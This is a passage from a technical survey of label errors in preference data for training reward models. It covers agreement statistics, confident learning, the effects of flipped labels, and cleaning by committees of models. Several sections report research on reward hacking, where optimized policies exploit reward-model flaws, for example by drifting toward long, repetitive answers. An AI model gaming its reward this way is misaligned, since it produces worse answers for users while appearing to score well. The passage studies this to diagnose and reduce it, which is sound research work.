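independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

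*JABER* (2026) proposes a model that treats a correct label and a shared bias as two possible explanations of agreement, and updates both as new judgments arrive. Telling which explanation is right still requires evidence from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. In the example above, the shorter response would be better in about 30 of 100 trusted pairs, and both length-pickers would get all of those pairs wrong.

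### Confident learning

The Dawid-Skene method needs labels from several annotators for the same pair, which most preference datasets lack. Confident learning needs only one label per pair, because it uses predictions from a model trained on the rest of the dataset in place of other annotators' labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assumes that every example has a true label and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that true label, not on the example's content.

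To apply this to preference pairs, the auditor shuffles the responses so that each label is "first" or "second". The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split the pairs into four parts, train a model on three of them and predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until every pair has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for "first", equal to the average predicted probability of "first" among pairs with that label. Do the same for "second".
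3. Count the pairs labeled "first" whose predicted probability of "second" reaches the threshold for "second", and vice versa. These are the suspected flips. Leave out pairs that reach neither threshold.
4. Scale the counts up to the whole dataset.

Suppose 500 pairs have the label "first". Of these, 300 reach the threshold for "first", 60 reach the threshold for "second" and 140 reach neither. The estimated share of flipped labels is 60/360, or about 17%, although the method has flagged only 60/500, or 12%, of the pairs. Auditors should specify which figure they are reporting.

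Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, after flipping some labels at random with probabilities that depended on the true class. The method assumes errors of this kind. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning to the same collection and found that the errors it identified did not match the ones people recognized.

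The estimate also depends on the model. If its predictions are unrelated to the labels, both thresholds will be close to 50% and the method will flag about half of the dataset, even if every label is correct. A model can also fit the labels too well. One trained on the hurried team's labels would learn their rule perfectly, so the method would flag nothing, even though 30% of the labels are wrong.

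### Why one label per pair is not enough

Even with a perfect model, one label per pair cannot show whether an unusual label is a mistake or a sincere opinion. Let $p$ be the share of people who really prefer the first response, and ε the chance that a label records the opposite of what the annotator prefers. The share of labels that favor the first response is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

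Xu, Ye and colleagues use this formula to relate recorded labels to true preferences. The same $q$ of 70% could come from people who are split 70 to 30 with no labels wrong, unanimous with 30% wrong, or split 80 to 20 with 17% wrong.

Confident learning estimates the same error rate in all three cases. If every pair has this 70/30 split and the model predicts the shares perfectly, the average predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which becomes the threshold. When a label records the less common choice, the model gives the other response 70%, which is above the threshold, so the method flags the label. It therefore reports an error rate of 30%, even if all of those annotators chose the response they intended to.

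Estimating preferences and error rates together doesn't remove the problem. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that their training method recovers the right preferences if the error rates are known, and that their estimates of the error rates converge if the preferences are known. Neither proof shows that an auditor can learn both from the labels alone.

To separate opinion from error, the auditor needs other data:

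| Extra data | Honest 70/30 split | Unanimous preference, 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from more people | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| A second label from the same person | matches the first 100% of the time | matches the first 58% of the time |
| Annotators' reviews of their own minority labels | they stand by them | they withdraw them |
| The same person's labels on similar pairs | usually favor the same kind of response | show no such pattern |

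The first row is a common trap. Extra annotators make the estimate of $q$ more precise, but they don't help to explain it.

Repeated labels can also measure how much disagreement comes from opinion and how much from error. Suppose $q$ is 70% and people repeat their choices 82% of the time. If their preferences are settled and their slips are independent, the repeat rate implies an error rate of 10%, and the formula then gives $p$ as 75%. Three-quarters of the minority labels would be sincere and one-quarter would be slips. Consistent misreadings of the instructions would still count as sincere.

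### Three estimates for HH-RLHF

| Estimate | Who or what gave the second opinion | Items | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.97% | a classifier | 321,600, apparently single responses | a label the classifier considers unlikely |
| about 25% | Anthropic's researchers | about 320 test pairs | departure from a true answer that everyone misses equally often |
| 18.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | random test pairs | a clearly wrong choice, with toss-ups excluded |

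The highest figure comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where Cleanlab, a program for confident learning, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. That total is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, so the classifier probably judged chosen and rejected responses one at a time. If so, when a good response was rejected in favor of a better one, its label will look wrong because the classifier did not see the better response.

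This alone can produce a substantial estimated error rate. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, annotators always pick the better of two random responses, and the classifier knows each response's quality exactly. A response of quality $u$ then wins with probability $u$, and both of confident learning's thresholds are two-thirds. It flags chosen responses with quality below one-third and rejected responses with quality above two-thirds. These make up 11% of all responses, and the scaled-up estimate is 17%, even though no label is wrong. A less accurate classifier would push both figures toward 50%.

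The other datasets that Pan and colleagues checked fit this explanation. The estimates were low for HelpSteer (3.58%), UltraFeedback (6.09%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%), which all rate responses individually, and highest for SHP (47.77%), which compares Reddit comments. Human annotation cannot explain the difference, because HelpSteer's ratings also come from people. The low estimates don't prove that the labels are good. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and a classifier could easily learn any consistent bias in them.

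The error rate of about 25% follows from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, if both groups make independent errors at the same rate. With about 320 pairs, the margin on the agreement rate is ±5 points, so the implied error rate could be from 20% to 30%. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

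The assumption of equal error rates matters even more. The agreement among OpenAI's researchers implies that they erred 16% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers erred at the same rate, the crowd workers' error rate would be 31%. Some of those errors would be differences in interpretation, since Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* obtained the 18.4% from random test pairs, which served as a control for its audit. Gemini saw each pair and its label next to a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict with it, with instructions to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong and to ignore toss-ups. In one clear case from the audit, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home, and the annotator preferred a response that suggests a test drive over one that recommends the bus or an Uber.

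The 18.4% estimate depends on how readily the model marks a label as wrong. On the same set of suspicious test pairs, Gemini marked 38.4% of the labels as wrong, Llama 4 Maverick 35.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 25.2%. If Claude also marked proportionally fewer labels as wrong on random pairs, the estimate would fall to about 12%. Gemini's rate also varied across random samples of the training data, from 14.9% to 19.7%.

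Excluding toss-ups probably explains much of the gap between the estimates. When three other models had to pick the better response in every test pair, they disagreed with the recorded label 35% to 39% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers did. If 18% of labels were clearly wrong and another 37% of pairs were toss-ups, a judge who disagreed with every wrong label and half the toss-up labels would disagree with about 37% of labels overall. Other combinations would also fit, but in this one only 18% of labels need correcting.

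An auditor could test this explanation by having the same people label 400 random pairs twice, with "too close to call" as an option. If the explanation is right, they should choose that option for about a third of the pairs, and their firm choices should contradict the recorded label on about 18%.

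## What random label errors do to trained models

To test whether an error rate predicts harm, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and train a model on the altered data. They know how many errors they added, but not how many the dataset already contained.

### Why accuracy survives

Shen and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and a set of chatbot comparisons from LMSYS. Accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Those percentages look high partly because guessing is right half the time. A model that keeps 79% of a 70% peak is right only 55% of the time. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, so size did not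 guarantee robustness.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result after making half of the training labels arbitrary. An arbitrary label is still correct about half the time, so this reversed roughly a quarter of the labels. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, so the model lost a quarter of its lead over guessing.

The Bradley-Terry loss explains why accuracy holds up. Let $p$ be the probability that an unflipped label favors response A over response B, and $q$ the same probability after flipping a random share ε of labels. The earlier formula for $q$ rearranges to

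$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss on such a pair and its slope are

$$L(\Delta) = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. As long as ε is below 50%, $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$, so the score difference keeps its sign and the model picks the same winner. But the difference shrinks:

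| Score difference without flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Large differences shrink the most because no difference can exceed $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 0.85 when 30% of labels are flipped. The same argument applies to DPO, where Δ measures how far the policy has moved toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Random errors therefore make the policy move less but in the same direction.

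This derivation assumes that the model has enough data to learn $q$ accurately and that the error rate is below 50% on every kind of pair. Much of the harm in the experiments below occurs because one of these assumptions fails.

### Less confident reward models

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities drifted toward 50%, as expected. Models trained on HH-RLHF reached 50% sooner than those trained on some other datasets, which the researchers take as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. However, the formula implies that flips shrink every probability's distance from 50% by the same factor, whatever the original error rate, so datasets differ only in their starting point. HH-RLHF could also start closer to 50% because the responses in its pairs are closer in quality.

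Calibration is also a poor guide to label quality. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the added errors happened to reduce that.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how fast the scores of chosen and rejected responses converge as more labels are flipped. Wu flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point. The average score difference halved at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. According to the derivation, it should halve by 25%, so the larger model did not behave like an ideal fit. That result comes from only three training runs, but it suggests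 that an auditor can't infer the error rate from the size of the score differences.

### How many labels errors cost

Errors also make a dataset less informative. Suppose responses with a certain trait win 55% of clean comparisons. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, those responses win only 52%. Their lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 2, so distinguishing it from chance takes (5/2)² = 6.25 times as many labels.

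More generally, for traits that only slightly affect the choice, the required number of labels grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2A_o - 1}.$$

The right-hand side uses the earlier relation between the error rate and the agreement rate $A_o$, which assumes independent and equally likely errors. Under those assumptions, an auditor can estimate the cost of noise from agreement alone:

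| Error rate | Agreement rate | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 73% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 63% | 4 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 times |

The amount of data needed to make up for random label errors rises slowly at first and then very quickly. It quadruples when the error rate goes from 30% to 40%, and quadruples again from 40% to 45%. No single error rate is safe for everyone, because a developer with a large dataset can accept a higher rate than one with a small dataset.

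### A stronger model in place of people

Accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence of a policy's true quality, and measuring that quality with people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They labeled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model. If the proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the reward.

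The design makes it easy to take thousands of measurements and allows exact control over label errors. Its weakness is that the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If the gold model scores empty flattery highly, a policy that flatters will look successful.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used this design to study label errors in summarization and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses written by a 770-million-parameter policy. The researchers corrupted the labels, trained the policy on them with DPO, and counted how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's.

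When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. This sharp drop is roughly where we would expect it from the table above. Trained policies still beat the starting model at a 45% error rate, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the policy slightly worse. Penalizing the policy more heavily for moving away from the starting model generally did not help, which makes sense if the problem is missing information.

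### Does the type of error matter?

Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the error rate determines performance and the type of error does not. They compared three types:

- Random errors flip every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic errors are more likely when the two responses have similar gold scores.
- Gaussian errors come from adding an independent random amount to each response's gold score and then choosing the higher total.

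None of these favors a response trait such as length or flattery. In all three, the better response in every pair is also more likely to win than lose, as the derivation requires. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion only for errors that weaken the preference signal without reversing it.

It doesn't cover errors like those of the hurried annotators who always pick the longer response, whose error rate is also 30%.

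Wu's experiment shows that the pattern of errors can matter even without such a bias. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Flipping the pairs with large differences changed 23% of the reward model's choices. Flipping those with small differences changed 40%, almost as many as the 44% changed by flipping half of all labels at random. Real annotators probably do err most on close pairs, but they should get at most about half of them wrong, so Wu's test, which flipped all of the closest pairs, is harsher than ordinary carelessness.

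### When reward hacking begins

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a simple formula for the gold score under best-of-N sampling. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines, which the researchers call overoptimization. The peak can move a long way when β changes only a little. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it comes at about 1,400 samples. If β rises to 0.25, it comes at about 150.

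These researchers saw reward hacking even with error-free labels, so it doesn't require label errors. They also found that reward models trained on less data had lower gold scores and more overoptimization, and that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models did barely better than guessing. If random errors work like a loss of data, they should make hacking worse and perhaps make it start sooner.

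Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this while building *AlpacaFarm*, a cheap simulator that uses language models in place of human annotators. When they trained policies on real human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. When they used labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were far more consistent than human labels, win rates kept rising. The decline returned when they used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels.

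The flips mattered more than the variety of annotators. Flips alone produced a decline in best-of-N sampling, but the pool of 13 annotators without flips did not. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused a decline. This threshold probably depends on the amount of data. The simulator used 10,000 prompts for preferences, and by the rule above, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are worth about 2,500 clean ones.

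The consistent labels also produced a better policy. People preferred its responses to those of a reference model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the policy trained on noisy simulated labels and 44% for the starting model. The two sets of labels came from different annotators, though, so the label flips may not explain the whole difference.

Similarly, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-N sampling, even with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a preference dataset of 46,000 prompts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated this setup and found reward hacking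 even without flipped labels, but it was more pronounced with 25% flipped or with less training data.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that reward hacking requires annotator inconsistency. The inconsistency more likely brings the decline within the range that researchers can practically test.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the largest recent replication, tests how much more data can compensate for label errors. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In one condition, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always choosing the response with the higher gold score. This changed 33.6% of the labels. Two annotators who chose this way would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, a range that includes the 63% reported for HH-RLHF.

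The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both with and without this noise. The fit was slightly looser with noise ($R^2$ of 0.95 instead of 0.99 for the smallest proxy). Growth this slow means that adding or losing data changes the score only a little. If flipping 25% of labels is like losing three-quarters of the data, then at 300,000 comparisons it would remove about a fifth of the improvement gained since 600 comparisons. That is a rough estimate, and Aouad and colleagues selected among sampled responses instead of training a policy.

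There is less evidence from trained policies. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and compared ordinary reward model training with a method that ignores suspicious labels. Their method reduced the reward model's squared error by 36%, but policies trained with it scored only 1 to 5 points higher on safety tests. They attribute the lower scores after ordinary training to reward hacking, but they did not track learned and true rewards during training, so a less accurate reward model could also be the cause.

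### Which behavior the policy exploits

The error rate may help predict when hacking begins, but it can't be used to predict what the policy will do. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, policies trained against a single reward model drifted toward long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy named it and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The label flips were random, so they can't have favored long answers.

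A preference for length may come from the reward model itself. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Labels with half flipped contain no information about length or anything else, so the tendency must come from the model or the training process. The two figures use different correlation measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, and that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

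Random flips can also create exploitable errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, but more slowly. A reward model's errors aren't independent, because the model generalizes from each wrong label to similar responses.

Suppose a trait has no effect on quality, and annotators compare responses with and without it in 10,000 pairs. Flipping 25% of the labels typically changes the trait's win rate by about 0.4 points. With only 40 pairs, the typical change is about 7 points. A policy that searches widely for high scores can find such rare traits and produce them constantly. Another random set of flips at the same error rate would favor different traits.

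Results from ensembles suggest that some exploits are specific to individual reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. With 25% of labels flipped, best-of-N sampling still overoptimized when it used the average of the five scores, but not when it used the lowest. If all five models had overrated the same bad responses, taking the lowest score would not have helped.

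Validation loss did not reveal which models were vulnerable to overoptimization. Among reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing policies. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained policies on UltraFeedback with several versions of DPO. The policy that classified held-out pairs most accurately did not produce the best responses. They suggest it had learned weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

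An auditor could train several reward models and look for responses that they score very differently. Coste and colleagues found that these differences were much larger from the start when 25% of labels were flipped. But reward models trained on identical labels may all learn the same accidental preference for a rare trait. Training each model on a different random half of the pairs would make such preferences easier to detect, although each model would have less data.

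## Checking labels with other models

An auditor can also use reward models or general-purpose language models to find labels that may be wrong. The reward models can be existing ones or ones trained on the dataset itself. Checking labels this way costs much less than collecting new human ones, so the auditor can check every pair. But these models were also trained on preference data, so they may have learned the same errors the auditor is looking for.

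### Score differences

To check a dataset against itself, the auditor splits the pairs into parts, as in confident learning, and scores each part with a reward model trained on the others. For a pair in part $k$, the score difference is

$$d = r_{-k}(x,y_c) - r_{-k}(x,y_r),$$

where $r_{-k}$ is the reward model trained without part $k$. A clearly negative difference means that the label conflicts with patterns in the rest of the data. Here too, the share of flagged pairs is not an error rate. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF matched only 68% of the test labels. A check of this kind would therefore flag about three in ten pairs, including close calls and minority tastes.

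In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the differences between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the rejected response scored higher. In one pair with a difference of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The models scored the same pairs they had trained on, so they may have memorized some wrong labels that a held-out check would catch.

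GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs, and its labels matched the recorded ones more often when the differences were higher. They matched for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest differences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

The researchers also sorted the training pairs by score difference and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports that flipping the labels in those two tenths made the data about as useful as normal data.

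The way the pairs were selected would produce this result whether or not the labels were wrong, so the result doesn't prove that they were. The lowest-ranked pairs are the ones whose labels go against the usual patterns, so a model trained on them learns the reverse of those patterns. Sincere labels from people with unusual tastes would have the same effect.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter out pairs whose difference is small, whatever its sign. They had GPT-4 label 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest differences, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest. In the fifth with the largest differences, its answers matched the recorded labels 83% of the time. The filter therefore removes pairs with no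 clear winner, but it would keep the pair about studying for a test, whose difference of −5.86 is large.

### Votes from existing reward models

A reward model trained on the dataset under audit can learn its errors, so Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight public reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Each model votes for the response it scores higher. They sorted HH-RLHF by the number of models that agreed with the label:

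| Models that agree with the label | Share of HH-RLHF | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | flip the label |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | remove harmlessness pairs, keep helpfulness pairs |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | keep |
| 8 | 37.1% | keep |

In one pair where no model agreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator preferred a response that suggests asking the dog.

The researchers based their treatment of each group on a human check, in which three people relabeled 40 pairs from each group and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". When no model agreed with the original label, the human labelers usually didn't agree with it either. In the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, they often called both responses bad, for example when both gave harmful advice. Changing the label can't fix such a pair, so the researchers removed this group, about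 8% of the dataset.

They called the result HH-Clean and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on it. GPT-4o compared this model's responses to 100 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, and the HH-Clean model won or tied 77% of the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ±8 points. Counting ties as successes also inflates the figure, since two equally good models that tied on 20% of prompts would each score 60%. The model trained on the original data won only 23% of the comparisons, so the HH-Clean model won more often unless more than half were ties.

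Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy on test labels rose from 72% to 83%. That comparison is much weaker, because each model predicted the labels in its own version of the test set. A committee that removes or flips the labels it disagrees with will make the resulting labels easier to predict, whether or not they are right.

### A language model as a second annotator

The auditor can ask a language model which response is better, once with the chosen response first and once with it second. If both answers favor the rejected response, the auditor flags the label. If the answers differ, the model has no stable preference, and the auditor should ignore its answers for that pair. Suppose the model picks the first response regardless of content on 20% of pairs. Asking once in random order would flag about half of those pairs, or about 10% of the dataset, by chance, while asking in both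 orders would flag none.

The instructions can also tell the model to ignore particular response traits, if the auditor already knows which ones the labels reward.

### Influence on other pairs

Another approach is to measure whether a pair helps a model get other pairs right. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by averaging the effect of adding pair $i$ to every possible subset $S$ of the rest of the dataset:

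$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset $D$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $S$, measured on a small set of trusted pairs. A pair with a negative value lowers accuracy on average. The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of $D$, which is impossible for real datasets. Even 100 training runs on HH-RLHF would take about 2,600 GPU-hours.

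*First-Order In-Context Shapley* avoids both the retraining and the trusted set. For each pair, the method finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model then gives a probability for the recorded choice, first without examples and then with each neighbor and its label as an example. If a neighbor lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, its influence is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. The method averages these influences, compares the result with those of nearby pairs and flags very low or very high values. A very low value means that the neighbors' labels contradict this one, while a very high value usually means that the model gave the label a low probability without examples, so almost any example raised it. Scoring all 160,800 training pairs took less than ten GPU-hours.

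The researchers flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs, compared with 18.4% of random ones. Reviewing flagged pairs would therefore find about 1.7 times as many errors as reviewing the same number of random pairs, but it would miss most of the errors in the test set. If 18.4% of all test labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, that is about 1,570 labels, and the flagged pairs contain only about 140 of them.

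A short trial run might work slightly better. After 600 steps of DPO training, a pair's loss better predicted which training labels Gemini would reject (AUROC 0.71 instead of 0.66) and took a similar amount of compute. An auditor can run a trial and discard the model, which addresses the researchers' objection that this information arrives only after training has begun.

### Which methods help across datasets

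Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its responses. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
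| Majority vote of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Score difference, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Score difference, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only complex prompts, labels unchecked | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. When Yeh and Li tried it with eight training algorithms, it beat training on the uncleaned data in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it did so in only 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

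Flipping labels was usually worse than leaving them alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping by majority vote halved the score, yet with GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model still won or tied 55% of its comparisons with the model trained on uncleaned data. A win-tie rate slightly above 50% therefore does not show that cleaning helped.

The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that corrected labels explain the gains. That method keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts without checking any labels, and it still beat no cleaning by a wide margin on two datasets. When the researchers read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had voted against, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Removing such pairs may help even if their labels are right. The researchers didn't test removing the same number of random pairs, which would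 have been a useful control.

Yeh and Li think voting beats GPT-4o partly because a single judge has to guess when both responses are harmful, and so keeps about half of those pairs. They expect the committee's votes on such pairs to be mixed, making removal more likely. But their voting rule implies that removal is less likely, because it removes a pair only if at least four of the six models oppose the label. If all six guessed independently, that would happen 34% of the time, compared with about 50% for a single judge.

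### When the checker has the same bias

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels. Hurried annotators produced 900 of them by always picking the longer response, and careful annotators produced the other 100 by always picking the more accurate one. In 300 of the pairs, the shorter response is more accurate. The hurried annotators mislabeled 270 of these, and the careful ones labeled the other 30 correctly. A reward model trained on the dataset learns to prefer longer responses, so it agrees with the 270 wrong labels and flags the 30 correct ones. Flipping the flagged labels makes every label agree with the model but raises the error rate from 27% to 30%.

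The Shapley audit has the same weakness, because it compares each label with its neighbors' labels. Reward models trained elsewhere help only if they learned different biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from that leaderboard and scored the results with another public reward model, so the voters and that model may share some biases.

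General-purpose language models also often disagree about whether a label is wrong. When Gemini, Llama and Claude reviewed the flagged test pairs in the Shapley audit, any two of them agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Given how often each model reported an error, chance would produce agreement of 53% to 57% between two of them and 33% among all three.

The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, but these are too small to explain it. Gemini and Llama reported errors at nearly the same rate, so if they differed only in how bad a label had to be before they called it wrong, they would agree on almost 97% of pairs. The labels an auditor corrects therefore depend heavily on which model checks them.

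Low agreement suggests that the three models don't share all their biases, so an error that all three report is more credible. Three other models rejected the recorded label in 87% to 95% of the 38 such errors, but the researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect preferences that language models share. Among the flagged pairs that Gemini cleared, the other models rejected the human choice in 53% to 61% of cases, compared with 35% to 39% across the whole test set. Some flags may therefore only mark labels that language models tend to reject.

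### Checking the checkers with human labels

The auditor can find out how often a checker is right by comparing its labels with a small set of carefully verified human labels. Liu and colleagues built their pipeline around such a set. Annotators verified labels with the help of search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves. The team then looked for unverified pairs similar to the ones their reward model got wrong, and had language models label the unverified pairs after reading related human-verified examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

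In a second stage without human annotators, they trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a new pair if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or their best reward model so far. The final collection has 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million. To test the filter, they asked people to judge a sample of the kept and flipped labels:

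| Models that decide | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and best model combined | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the stronger one alone, so adding checkers isn't enough if they make similar mistakes. The last column may also explain why flipping failed in Yeh and Li's benchmark. If 60% of flips are right, 40% of the flipped labels are still wrong. By the earlier formula for random errors, 100 of these labels are worth about four clean ones, compared with about 71 if 92% of flips are right. A checker's mistakes are also unlikely to be random, so the model could learn the checker's bias from a batch of bad flips.

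Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of cleaner labels from that of more data. They trained reward models on an early, growing pool of pairs and averaged the scores on several benchmarks:

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, uncleaned | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

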